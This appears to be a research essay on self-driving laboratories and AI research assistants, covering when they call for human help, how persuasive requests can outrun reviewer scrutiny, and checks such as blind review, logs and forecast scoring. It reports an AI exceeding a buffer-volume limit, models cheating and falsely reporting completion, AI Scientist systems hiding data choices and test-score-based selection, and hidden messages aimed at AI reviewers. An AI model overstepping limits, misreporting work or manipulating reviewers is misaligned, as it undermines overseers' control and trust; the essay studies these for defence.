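The laboratory studies defects in diamond that behave like tiny magnets. Microwave pulses change their state, which affects how much light they emit. People built the apparatus and set limits on voltage and power, and a safety agent had to approve each experiment. Other agents proposed questions, and an agent acting as principal investigator judged those questions.

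This agent, which ran on GPT-6, rejected 75 proposals over about 30 hours. Many repeated the same few ideas, until another agent told the proposers to avoid them. It finally accepted the question of how many calibration measurements are needed to predict the defects' response to any sequence of up to L pulses. The agent proved that the answer is L² + 1, or 10 for sequences of up to three pulses.

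The first design for testing this result used nine three-pulse measurements and five shorter ones to predict four others. But ordinary interpolation, which estimates values between measured points, could predict the four from the nine alone. A correct prediction would therefore have given no reason to prefer the new theory, and the principal-investigator agent rejected the design.

The replacement used only five three-pulse measurements, along with the five shorter ones. For one combination of the four targets, interpolation now predicted 0 and the theory predicted 39.7. The measured value was 40.0, with a standard error of 0.4.

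The first design seems to have used the same kinds of pulses as the second, so limits on voltage and power would not have stopped it. The question that stopped it, which any reviewer can ask, was whether a simpler explanation could predict the same result.

This is a single case, and the agent that rejected the design had also developed the theory. The paper also does not show that all 75 rejections were right. The accepted question grew out of a proposal the agent had rejected earlier.

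### Physical faults

Self-driving laboratories most routinely call a person because something has jammed, spilled or run out. When A-Lab stops at night, a graduate student gets an email and a Slack message, logs in from bed, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem (Sisson, 2026, *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, Scientific American).

Sparkes and colleagues noted in 2010 that people could spot a flawed plastic plate, a faulty instrument or a plate in the wrong position more easily than the robot could. Such faults may not stop the machine, so the loop may keep running and learn from bad data.

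A model can sometimes detect a symptom of an experimental problem. In the Ginkgo project, GPT-5's early notes recorded that identical mixtures gave very different results, with a typical spread of more than 40% of the average. Staff diluted some reagents so that the robot could measure them more accurately, and changed others that were forming solids. The typical spread then fell to 17%.

A call for help with a fault should state what has stopped, which samples are at risk and how long they can wait, so that a student woken at 3 a.m. can tell whether the samples will survive until morning. It doesn't need a scientific argument.

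### Surprising results

A self-driving laboratory can sometimes investigate a surprising result without a person's help. In the Chalmers experiments, the researchers expected alanine, an amino acid, to serve as a control in a test of formic acid, which is toxic to yeast. Instead, alanine almost cancelled the acid's effect. The system analysed the chemicals inside the cells, then chose and tested the most promising compound in stock, aminoadipate, which partly protected the yeast. It could do this itself because the follow-up was among the experiments it was equipped to run.

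In the diamond laboratory, the first full run met all ten accuracy criteria but failed two controls, so the agents treated it as inconclusive. They found that the signal had drifted all morning and jumped by 2.9% at 11:48, when a lab member switched on the room lights. They changed the order of the measurements, kept the same criteria and reran the experiment, and everything passed.

The agents had written down beforehand that a failed control would make the result inconclusive. Without that rule, ten successes out of ten would have been tempting to accept. An assistant should ask a person when a control fails and it can't find the cause, because someone in the room may know about the lights.

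A laboratory should repeat an unusual result first, when a repeat takes little time and material, and ask a person only if the result persists. Asking about every unusual result would not work. With 29,527 mixtures, about 80 measurements would fall more than three standard errors from their predictions by chance, even if every prediction were right.

### Steps outside the menu

A-Lab failed to make 17 of its targets, and in 11 of those cases the reaction was too slow. Regrinding the powder partway through or heating it for longer might have helped, but the software couldn't choose those steps. When people reground some samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, they made two more of the targets. It would have been worthwhile to request regrinding from a person, but A-Lab had no way to send such a request.

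In its laboratory notes, GPT-5 kept suggesting reagents that weren't on Ginkgo's list, each with a reason and a range of concentrations to try. It made so many suggestions that the team asked it to rank them. Staff then bought those that were commercially available, which ruled out most of the enzymes it had suggested. GPT-5 used the new reagents sparingly at first, but several ended up in the best recipes.

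One request for a new reagent can therefore matter more than thousands of choices among existing ones. It also deserves more scrutiny, because somebody has to buy the reagent, check its hazards and confirm that the robot can handle it. After that, GPT-5 can use the reagent without asking again.

A system may also go beyond its permitted options without asking. In one design, GPT-5 tried to change the fixed volume of a buffer to make room for other reagents. The checking software missed this, and the wells received more liquid than the protocol allowed. The team then added a check for this. Limits should therefore be in software that the assistant can't change, as well as in its instructions.

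### Changes of goal

The Ginkgo loop aimed for the lowest cost per gram, but its best recipe depends on what the user wants to do with it.

| Recipe | Cost per gram, in tubes | Protein per litre, in 384-well plates |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | $422 | 0.29 g |
| Most balanced | $430 | 0.72 g |

Someone who works with tubes should choose the cheapest recipe, but someone who runs a robotic laboratory would probably pay 2% more for a recipe that makes about two and a half times as much protein in plates, although the 0.72 figure varied a lot between repeats. Experiments can't settle which user matters more, so the assistant should show people the options and let them choose.

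Goals can also be too easy to meet. A-Lab stopped looking for better recipes once the target made up more than half of the product. That threshold is sensible for showing that a material can be made, but a battery company that needs a pure sample would have to set a higher one.

Wik (2026) reports in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* that King, at Chalmers, says people remain essential for setting research priorities, interpreting the wider significance of results and overseeing ethics. A self-driving laboratory can still produce evidence that its goal is wrong, and it should report that evidence instead of pursuing a different goal without telling anyone.

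### Claims of discovery

A-Lab's original paper claimed 41 new materials from 58 targets. In 2024, Chemistry World reported that an outside critique had concluded that none of them was new. Whether the laboratory had made the materials it claimed was a separate question from whether anyone had made them before.

In their 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues acknowledged that people had raised concerns about both. The corrected paper counts 36 successes among 57 targets. Another four are inconclusive because the target's X-ray pattern was too similar to those of known materials. "New" now means only that the material was absent from the data used to train A-Lab's recipe software.

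The team has therefore withdrawn the claim that these materials were new to science, but it still says that A-Lab made 36 of them. The team got that number from its own manual re-analysis, which other scientists reviewed. Many of the samples contain substantial by-products, so the 36 materials were not all pure.

The loop could not have settled either question by running more recipes. Its software used X-ray patterns to estimate how much of the target was in each sample, so it would have repeated any mistake in reading those patterns when it analyzed more samples. And nothing in the loop measured whether a material was new.

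Adam made a similar mistake on a smaller scale. It concluded from tests with 11 chemicals that the gene YIL033C encodes the enzyme glutaminase. But the gene helps to regulate metabolism, which could also explain the results, and Adam's model of yeast didn't include that kind of regulation. The results supported Adam's hypothesis, so nothing in them would have prompted it to ask for help.

A self-driving laboratory should ask people outside its experimental loop to check any claim of discovery, even when all its results fit the claim. People confirmed three of the robot scientist Adam's conclusions with manual experiments and found support for six more in the literature.

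### How often people step in

Measured rates of human intervention are hard to find because most accounts of these laboratories describe what people did without reporting how often.

In the Ginkgo project, two of GPT-5's 480 plates (0.4%) had serious design flaws that people discovered only after the run. One was the plate with too much liquid. The wells in the other contained only glucose and ribose because of a mistake in converting units, so they made no protein.

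This low rate measures only flawed designs, not how often people helped. Staff also wrote all the robots' protocols, prepared the cell extract, and loaded and unloaded the machines. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) states that improving the protocols and handling the reagents required human oversight. At Chalmers, people reviewed every plan because the laboratory's safety rules required it.

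Even a reliable robot may need help often. Suppose an experiment has 20 steps, each of which works 99% of the time, and the laboratory runs ten experiments overnight. The chance that at least one step fails and somebody gets a message is 87%. If each step worked 99.9% of the time, the chance would be 18%.

To measure a self-driving laboratory's autonomy, its staff should record each human intervention, including its cause, the time a person spent on it and any samples lost. They should count each cause separately, because better grippers would reduce jams but not disputes about whether a material is new.

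### What carries over to open-ended research

Closed loops can run experiments without a justification for each one because each is cheap, people have already accepted the risks, and one measurement shows how well it worked. Open-ended research often lacks all three conditions. A new hypothesis may need a method that the laboratory has never used, and success may be hard to define. A-Lab needed about ten recipes for every target it made, which would be far too many if each one took a technician a week.

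The Ginkgo team's experience with scoring designs doesn't apply here either. Review may add little when a laboratory can run nearly everything, but in the diamond laboratory it prevented a run that could not have tested the theory.

The occasions for asking a person are much the same in both settings, but their frequency changes.

| Occasion | In a closed loop | In open-ended research |
|---|---|---|
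| Physical fault | Stop, protect the samples and alert whoever is on call | The same, although a human executor may notice first |
| Surprising result | Repeat it, and ask if it persists or a control fails without a known cause | Ask sooner, because a repeat may take weeks |
| Step outside the menu | Make a full request | Make a full request, which will be the usual case |
| Change of goal | Ask | Ask, and expect to do so more often |
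| Claim of discovery | Have people outside the loop check it | Do this before another expensive experiment relies on it |

Approval in advance can still work for the routine parts of open-ended research. In the enzyme example, the biochemist could let the assistant spend up to $150 on gels and light scattering, and use up to two hours of the technician's time, 100 micrograms of enzyme and three frozen tubes. The assistant could then order the gel and, if the result was negative, the light scattering, without asking again.

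The limits should apply to the total as well as to each test. Otherwise, an assistant could order a hundred cheap gels without asking. It would still have to ask before booking mass spectrometry or thawing a fourth tube. It should also ask if the frozen enzyme were inactive, because that would cast doubt on the observation that the damage happened overnight in the fridge.

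## Can a persuasive request escape scrutiny?

When an experiment isn't on a pre-approved list, an AI research assistant has to convince a reviewer before anyone will run it. A convincing request may still describe a poor experiment, and assistants might get better at convincing reviewers without getting better at choosing experiments.

### The argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

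1. Many requests that look good to a reviewer are not good.
2. Developers who train an assistant on people's approval push it towards requests that look good. A laboratory does the same if it keeps whichever assistant wins approval most often.
3. Reviewers are short of time, so they often can't tell which of the good-looking requests are good.
4. Approval can therefore rise without quality rising.

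A simple model shows how far a request's score can diverge from its quality. Suppose a reviewer's score is the request's quality plus its gloss, meaning anything that raises the score without improving the experiment. Quality and gloss are independent and follow bell curves, with a standard deviation of one point for quality. The assistant writes 100 drafts and submits the one the reviewer would score highest. The table compares that draft with an average one.

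| Standard deviation of gloss | Rise in score | Rise in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 point | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 points | 7.9 | 0.8 |

If q and g are the standard deviations of quality and gloss, the share of the higher score that comes from quality is q² / (q² + g²). A laboratory can use the same fraction to shrink uncertain estimates, with random error in place of gloss. But an assistant can learn to produce gloss, unlike lucky random errors, so more training may keep raising the score.

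Quality rises in every row, so the premises don't guarantee that it will stay the same. It does so only if the drafts are all about equally good, or if adding gloss lowers quality. For example, an assistant might leave out a control because a shorter design looks more elegant. The premises do support the conclusion that approval becomes a worse guide to quality.

### Is judging easier than producing?

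The argument is much weaker if judging a request is far easier than writing a good one. Commenters on the Alignment Forum debated whether it is in *A minimal viable product for alignment*. They were discussing Jan Leike's plan to have AI systems help with alignment research, which studies how to make AI do what people intend.

One critic objected that rewarding strategies that look promising to a human reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. A defender of the plan replied that judging work is much easier than producing it in mathematics, and often in physics and computer science too. The critic answered that those fields have precise definitions of what they study, which alignment still lacks.

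Another commenter illustrated the problem with made-up numbers. Suppose 2^200 possible proposals would look promising to a reviewer, but only 2^100 of those are correct. A promising proposal picked at random would then have a 1 in 2^100 chance of being correct, and choosing by appearance could not improve the odds.

The defender pointed out that this counting argument applies equally to people, and would imply that almost everything persuasive they write about alignment is wrong. Nobody picks proposals at random, so what matters is how the writer searches for them. The critic answered that people can partly observe their own reasoning and so have grounds to trust it, whereas a reviewer sees only an AI's output.

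The two sides were closer on the effect of time. The defender accepted that fooling people is easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, but expected the reverse in a long evaluation with well-informed critics looking for flaws.

A third example was AES, a widely used method of encryption. A sceptic guessed that designing it took perhaps 10% as much effort as learning which attacks a good design must resist. Judging may therefore be easy only after a field has spent years learning what goes wrong. Biochemists have done this for gels, so they can spot a bad gel request fairly easily, but they may have no such experience with a method that an assistant has just invented.

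How developers train the assistant also affects whether it learns to fool reviewers. One commenter noted that a system that only imitates existing research is under no special pressure to do so. A laboratory could still introduce that pressure by keeping the assistants whose requests it approves most often.

### Errors that survive review

An assistant's errors can become hard to find even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why this happens on tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Training on human feedback discourages the mistakes that people notice, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those people are least likely to catch.

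Suppose an assistant's requests contain 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90 of the obvious errors and 20 of the subtle ones, and training then removes exactly those.

| | Errors in the requests | Reviewers catch | Reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 | 110 | 90 |
| After training | 90 | 25 | 65 |

The assistant has improved, and fewer errors get past the reviewers. But reviewers now catch 28% of the errors instead of 55%, and they find so few that checking may seem a waste of time. If they stop, all 90 remaining errors will get through, as many as got through before the training. The outcome could be worse if training also taught the assistant new mistakes that people don't notice, a possibility this example leaves out.

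Bowkis and colleagues also say that AI errors may be hard to spot because some don't resemble human mistakes. For example, an agent testing whether another model is scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the purpose of the test to the model. They add that AI systems produce more research, so reviewers may have to hurry.

Their paper is an argument rather than an experiment, and it concerns AI safety research, where an undetected error could lead a company to release a dangerous system. They accept that most fields can correct such errors through later work. Wet labs usually can too, although a correction can take months.

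### Advocacy, overselling and deception

A persuasive request can be honest. Suppose the laboratory's evidence supports a 0.5 probability that a protease destroyed the enzyme, and three assistants each request the gel.

| | Assistant's own estimate | Estimate in the request |
|---|---|---|
| Honest advocacy | 0.5 | 0.5, with the best case for running the gel |
| Unintended overselling | 0.8, because training favoured confident claims | 0.8 |
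| Deliberate deception | 0.5 | 0.8, to win approval |

An assistant that oversells and one that deceives could submit identical requests, so a reviewer can't tell them apart by reading. The difference still matters because a laboratory can correct for consistent overselling by lowering the assistant's probabilities. If the assistant knowingly misstates its estimates, the laboratory also has to doubt its protocols, hazard lists and reports of results.

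The argument about approval and quality requires only that models oversell their requests, but current models can also cheat and misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Such behaviour seems to be more common on harder tasks, so these figures probably overstate the rates for ordinary work.

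### Does training on approval make errors more convincing?

The best-known experiment on this question is no longer good evidence. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models with rewards meant to imitate human approval. People then had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a computer program.

After the training, the share of answers that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by about 24 points for the texts and 18 for the programs.

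However, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. It corrects one of the experiments and finds no support for the original claims. It doesn't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and a forum version, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, adds that this has happened in practice.

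More recent evidence is limited. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) found that training a model on examples of persuasive text increased its effect on people's attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training on preferences had no measurable effect. So developers can deliberately make a model more persuasive, but this study doesn't show that ordinary training on approval does so or makes wrong answers more convincing. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have successfully repeated the original test.

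### How persuasive AI systems are

The evidence that AI systems are persuasive, whatever made them so, is much stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with skilled people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes.

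The next table gives the average shift in agreement that each group of people produced, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

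The debaters included four world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI still outperformed the debaters, but its lead disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as they did. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits and 12 with them.

Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

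In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a fundraising firm raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Reviewing a proposal differs from chatting about politics or charity, and the participants were paid online volunteers. The AI's influence on attitudes also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. But this fading does little to protect a laboratory, because it spends the money soon after the reviewer approves the proposal.

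### Trust in an assistant that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that when an assistant keeps giving people bad advice, they stop trusting it mainly when somebody tells them the right answers.

In one of the experiments, students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed some of them with an AI. In the first four discussions, the AI argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student had been very confident in (95% on average). The table shows how often the AI changed the student's mind in the fifth discussion.

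| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the answers after each discussion | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn the answers | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row could be due to chance, so students who never learned the answers trusted the two assistants about equally. In another experiment, students who learned the answers recognised that the AI was often wrong but couldn't tell whether it was mistaken or had been told to mislead them. It had been told to mislead them, so these figures show the effect of deliberate deception, not of ordinary overselling.

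A laboratory gets this kind of feedback only for the experiments it runs, and often months later.

### Saying "I don't know"

A reviewer should sometimes conclude that a request contains too little information to judge. AI advice may make people less willing to reach that conclusion. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about obscure visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let them decline to answer any question.

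In the first study, people declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In the second, having AI available raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

The researchers deliberately chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong, so the fall in accuracy doesn't show that AI advice is usually harmful. The fall in participants' willingness to decline to answer is more relevant here, since they had little reason to be so sure.

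Financial incentives helped only a little. In the third study, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and were reminded of this before every question. They declined 41% of the time without AI and 8% with it. A reviewer responsible for a laboratory's budget has far more at stake and may be more careful.

### Warning labels

One precaution is to warn reviewers that an AI wrote the request and may be too agreeable. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested such warnings on 2,610 people, who discussed a real personal conflict with an AI instructed to treat their behaviour as justified.

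A banner saying only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Stronger banners, which warned that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong, reduced trust in its morality by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and made it seem less objective. But these warnings didn't reliably make people less convinced they had been in the right, or more willing to repair the relationship.

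The study may have missed a small effect of the stronger warnings, since its data can't rule out a reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in people's belief that they were right. Flattery about a personal quarrel also works differently from an argument for an experiment. Still, reviewers who say a warning has made them more sceptical may not have changed their decisions.

### Scientists as reviewers

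None of these experiments tested scientists at work. No study seems to have measured whether persuasive wording sways the grant reviewers or laboratory managers who decide which experiments to fund.

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to addressing this question. A human researcher and three AI models from 2025 each wrote eight one-page plans, one for each project. Four senior scientists, all co-authors of the paper, scored the 32 plans without being told who had written them.

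The human plans averaged 3.52 out of 5 and the AI plans 3.51, although AI reviewers were more lenient towards the AI plans. Nobody carried out the plans, so the similar scores could reflect similar quality or similarly persuasive writing. All the plans also followed the same short template, which left little room for persuasion.

*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) likewise found that working with AI did not significantly improve the scores experts gave to research proposals. But this comparison was rough, because the teams with and without AI worked on the same question in only one of 20 cases.

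The study by Si and colleagues provides clearer evidence of misplaced approval. Scores for AI ideas fell more than scores for human ideas once researchers had carried out the ideas. The gap was especially wide for effectiveness, where *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that AI ideas fell from 6.00 to 4.13 and human ideas only from 4.83 to 4.78.

The argument predicts this pattern, but it could have another cause. The AI's ideas may have been wrong but plausible, regardless of how it presented them. To separate the two explanations, researchers could write a plain and a persuasive version of each of several sound and unsound requests, then randomly assign the versions to reviewers. If reviewers approved unsound requests more often when they were worded persuasively, wording would be a real danger.

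### Expert reviewers

One reply to the argument is that experts are harder to fool than students and online volunteers. Some of the evidence supports this. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI was 7.0 points more persuasive than human persuaders among people who knew relatively little about a policy, and 5.4 points more persuasive among people who knew more.

Jones and colleagues found something similar in the first discussion, which was about a question the student felt sure of. When the AI disagreed with them, students accepted its answer 84% of the time if it was right and 57% of the time if it was wrong. On questions they felt unsure about, they accepted right and wrong answers about equally often.

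Knowledge therefore helps people scrutinize a persuasive request, but they can still be misled. Their knowledge often doesn't extend beyond their own field, so a biochemist who would quickly spot a bad gel design may have to take an assistant's word about the statistics. Reviewers with the right expertise still need time to use it.

### Clear arguments

Another reply is that a well-argued request makes errors easier to find. If the assistant explains how its observations led it to request the gel, a reviewer can look for a faulty step. A request without that reasoning would be less persuasive but no safer. Penalising good arguments would also penalise assistants that argue honestly.

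This reply depends on the reviewer having time to check the steps. If each claim takes two minutes to check, 12 claims take 24 minutes and 37 take 74. Once checking every claim would take longer than the reviewer has, adding claims makes a request more convincing and leaves a larger share of it unchecked. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a rapid stream of claims could leave people better informed or overwhelm them.

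Clear reasoning is also different from polish. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026), an essay on research funding, argues that AI has made polish easier to produce and so less useful as a sign of competence, but that review systems still reward it.

### The experiment as a test

The best reply is that the experiment will test the claim. However well an assistant argues that a protease is cutting the protein, the gel may show no fragments. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is similarly more hopeful about evaluating AI research in what he calls normal science, where people can check the work with experiments or mathematics, than in fields such as philosophy, where they mostly have to think it through. Most wet-lab requests belong to normal science.

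But the result tests only some of the claims in a request.

| Claim in the request | Does running the gel test it? |
|---|---|
| A protease cut up the enzyme | Yes, if the gel could have come out negative |
| The probability of a positive result is 0.5 | Only when combined with many other predictions |
| The right remedy is worth $2,000 | No |
| No cheaper test would do | No |
| The procedure is safe | Not reliably, since one safe run says little about a rare accident |

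The reply fails completely if the experiment was very unlikely to produce a result against the hypothesis. Suppose the assistant counts any trace of fragments as a positive result. A trace appears 95% of the time if a protease is the cause, but also 90% of the time if it isn't, because most samples contain a little damaged protein. A positive result would raise the probability of a protease from 0.5 to only 0.51.

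Even with good experiments, a laboratory needs many results to check whether an assistant's confidence is justified. If the assistant gives its predictions a 70% probability but only half come true, the laboratory would need about 45 results for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

The reply also fails when the harm is wasted money. If a persuasive request led the biochemist to choose mass spectrometry, the test would correctly identify the cause, but no one could tell from its data that the two cheaper tests could have identified it for $475 less on average.

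An experiment may reveal that a request understated a hazard, but too late to prevent the harm. For example, the people running the experiment may learn that a warning about solvent fires was inadequate only when a fire starts.

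## How can a laboratory check a request without relying on its argument?

Running an experiment tests some of the claims in a request, but only after the laboratory has paid for it. Before then, the laboratory needs checks whose results don't depend on how well the assistant argues. The checks below form one procedure. Nobody seems to have tried the whole procedure in a wet lab, so the evidence for each part comes from tests of similar methods elsewhere, mostly in classrooms and software.

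### Judge the design before reading the case for it

The reviewer first sees only the question, the observations, the design, the cost and the rival hypotheses without their probabilities. They write down how likely each hypothesis seems and the most they would pay for the result. They see the assistant's probabilities, its estimate of the stakes and any accompanying argument only after writing these down.

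Someone who has already read "protease, 0.5" will struggle to come up with an independent number. Writing one down before reading the request also shows whether the argument changed the reviewer's mind. If they would have paid $60 for the gel beforehand and want to approve $100 afterwards, they should be able to name the fact that made the difference, such as the lack of protease inhibitor in the final buffer. If they can't, the wording probably persuaded them.

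*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) calls this kind of step a cognitive forcing function, a deliberate obstacle that makes people think before they accept a computer's advice. It cites a 2021 study in which delaying the AI's suggestion, or making people ask for it, led them to use the advice more critically. That study did not involve requests for experiments, but delaying an argument takes only a few minutes.

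A reviewer who looks at the request before reading its argument still relies on the assistant's choice of hypotheses and design. If the list of hypotheses omits the true cause, reading it before the argument doesn't make the omission easier to notice. For an expensive request, the reviewer can use the observations to write their own list of possible causes before seeing the assistant's.

### Make reviewers give a reason

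Tao and colleagues tested a second obstacle in a randomised experiment with 129 students on a data science course. Each student wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 suggested eight revisions, four sound and four flawed, as the researchers had instructed. The flawed suggestions were a made-up theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical reading of possible results, and a structure unsuited to a proposal.

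All the students accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, but about half also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

| | No reason required | Reason required |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

The top row shows a large, statistically significant fall, while the small rise in the middle row is not statistically significant. So the students didn't just become more suspicious of every suggestion. The share of accepted suggestions that were sound rose from about 55% to 68%.

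Asking for separate decisions did not help by itself. In another group, which could accept the whole list with one click, 32% did so. Almost the same share accepted the whole list among students who had to make eight separate decisions without reasons. A form with more boxes to tick may therefore add work without making people think more carefully.

Students who didn't accept everything typically took about five minutes to make all eight decisions when they wrote reasons, and about two minutes when they didn't. The extra time would be trivial for a laboratory reviewing a few requests a week.

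Many of the reasons were poor, though. Students wrote "worth adding" or "it's reasonable", and some gave the same few words for every flawed suggestion. Of those who rejected the made-up theory, only 14 mentioned that it might be false. More rejected it because it contradicted their argument or seemed irrelevant, reasons that could also lead them to reject a real theory they didn't like. Tao and colleagues suspect that the requirement mostly helps people who already know the subject.

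The work was ungraded, and half the suggestions were flawed on purpose, so the acceptance rates themselves won't carry over to a laboratory. The study also can't show whether the students benefited from giving reasons, from spending longer or from the hint that something might be wrong.

Tao and colleagues recommend more specific prompts. For each request, the laboratory could have the reviewer state on the form which result would change what the laboratory does next, and which of the observations the reviewer has checked. If the reviewer gives a reason that would fit any request, such as "useful experiment, reasonable cost", they should have to write another.

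### Get a second estimate of the value

Another person or model can estimate the experiment's value from the registered design, without seeing the assistant's argument or numbers. Withholding the argument seems to lose little. In Kanke's study, a fresh copy of a model forecast results about as well as the copy that had proposed the experiments.

The judge assigns a probability to each hypothesis, the laboratory supplies the stakes, and a program calculates the experiment's value. Suppose the judge gives the protease a probability of 0.8, oxidation 0.12 and clumping 0.08. If the remedy costs $2,000, the gel is worth $240, compared with $600 using the assistant's numbers. Both values exceed the gel's $100 cost, so the reviewer can approve it without deciding whether the judge or the assistant is right.

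If the judge put oxidation and clumping at only 0.04 each, the gel would be worth $80, less than it costs, and the disagreement would matter. The reviewer should then find out which piece of evidence accounts for the gap rather than average the estimates, because averaging would let an assistant win approval by exaggerating.

A model's estimate costs very little, but models miss some of the same problems, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than it seems. A judge model from a different developer may help, and a person should make the second estimate for expensive requests. Ho and colleagues found that a strict prompt can make a model reject most sound proposals, so the laboratory should first test the judge on old requests whose outcomes the laboratory knows.

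The judge also has to trust the observations in the request. If the assistant misreported how much activity the enzyme lost, the second estimate will be based on the same mistake.

### Look at the logs as well as the summary

A reviewer can find such mistakes by checking the assistant's working. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, measured how much this helps. They studied two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that carry out machine-learning research on a computer and write it up as a paper. The task was a puzzle in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes. The puzzle was invented, so the systems could not have seen it in training.

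Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 often used only part of the data, or generated new data, without mentioning it in the paper. They also chose which results to report partly by their scores on the final test, which should not have affected the choice. Luo and colleagues showed this by giving each system five candidate results and reversing the order of the test scores, leaving everything else the same. After the reversal, Agent Laboratory picked the candidate with the best training and validation results 43.5% of the time, down from 78.5%. The AI Scientist v2 picked the worst candidate nearly half the time.

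The researchers then had a language model look for five kinds of fault in research projects, half of which contained one. The model was right 53.7% of the time when it was given only the finished paper, barely better than guessing, and 81.5% of the time when it was also given the logs and code.

In a wet lab, an assistant might analyse the enzyme's activity in five ways and report only the analysis that shows the steepest fall. The request would look normal, but the log would contain all five analyses. The reviewer therefore needs the raw measurements, every analysis the assistant ran on them, and the results of the cheaper checks it says it tried.

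An auditor that is right 81.5% of the time would raise many false alarms. Suppose 10 in 100 requests contain a hidden fault, and the auditor is equally accurate on faulty and sound requests. It would catch about eight of the faults and flag about 17 sound requests, so about two out of three alarms would be false. A person has to check each alarm against the data, but this takes much less time than reading every log.

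Luo and colleagues told their auditor which faults to look for and planted some of the faults themselves. They warn that the auditor may miss unfamiliar faults and deliberate deception. They also mention that researchers have hidden messages in papers to get good reviews from AI systems, and a log could contain such messages too.

A reviewer can't rely on a log that the assistant can edit or leave things out of, so separate software should record instrument readings and commands as they happen. King calls for complete provenance, meaning a full record of where each result came from, and warns that AI Scientists could automate error. Zitnik envisages the AI keeping a record that links each result to the hypothesis behind it. That record would be useful, but a reviewer would still need the separate log to check the assistant.

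### Score the predictions

A laboratory can make exaggeration costly by scoring registered predictions. Suppose an assistant believes that a gel has a 0.3 chance of being positive but states 0.8 to make the request more appealing. Its expected Brier score, where lower is better, is:

0.3 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.46

If it had stated 0.3, its expected score would have been 0.21. In general, for an assistant that believes p and states q:

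expected score = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

The assistant can't reduce the p × (1 − p) part by changing what it states. The rest of the penalty is the square of the exaggeration, so the assistant does best by stating what it believes. But a small exaggeration adds very little. Stating 0.4 when it believes 0.3 adds only 0.01, and a laboratory would need a very large number of results to detect that difference.

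The laboratory also has to act on the score. It could let assistants with better records submit more requests, or use an assistant's record to correct its probabilities. Somebody other than the assistant should decide whether each result met its threshold.

Nobody can score the prediction in a refused request, which limits this check. If reviewers approve familiar ideas and refuse unusual ones, an assistant's record will cover only the familiar ones, and its forecasts for the unusual ones could be much worse or better. An assistant that values approval may also overstate the chance of success and accept a worse score, particularly if reviewers treat a high probability of success as a reason to approve.

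The other limit is that scoring forecasts alone rewards predictable experiments. An honest prediction of 0.5 has an expected score of 0.25, while an honest prediction of 0.95 has a better expected score, about 0.05. An assistant could improve its average by asking people to confirm things everybody knows.

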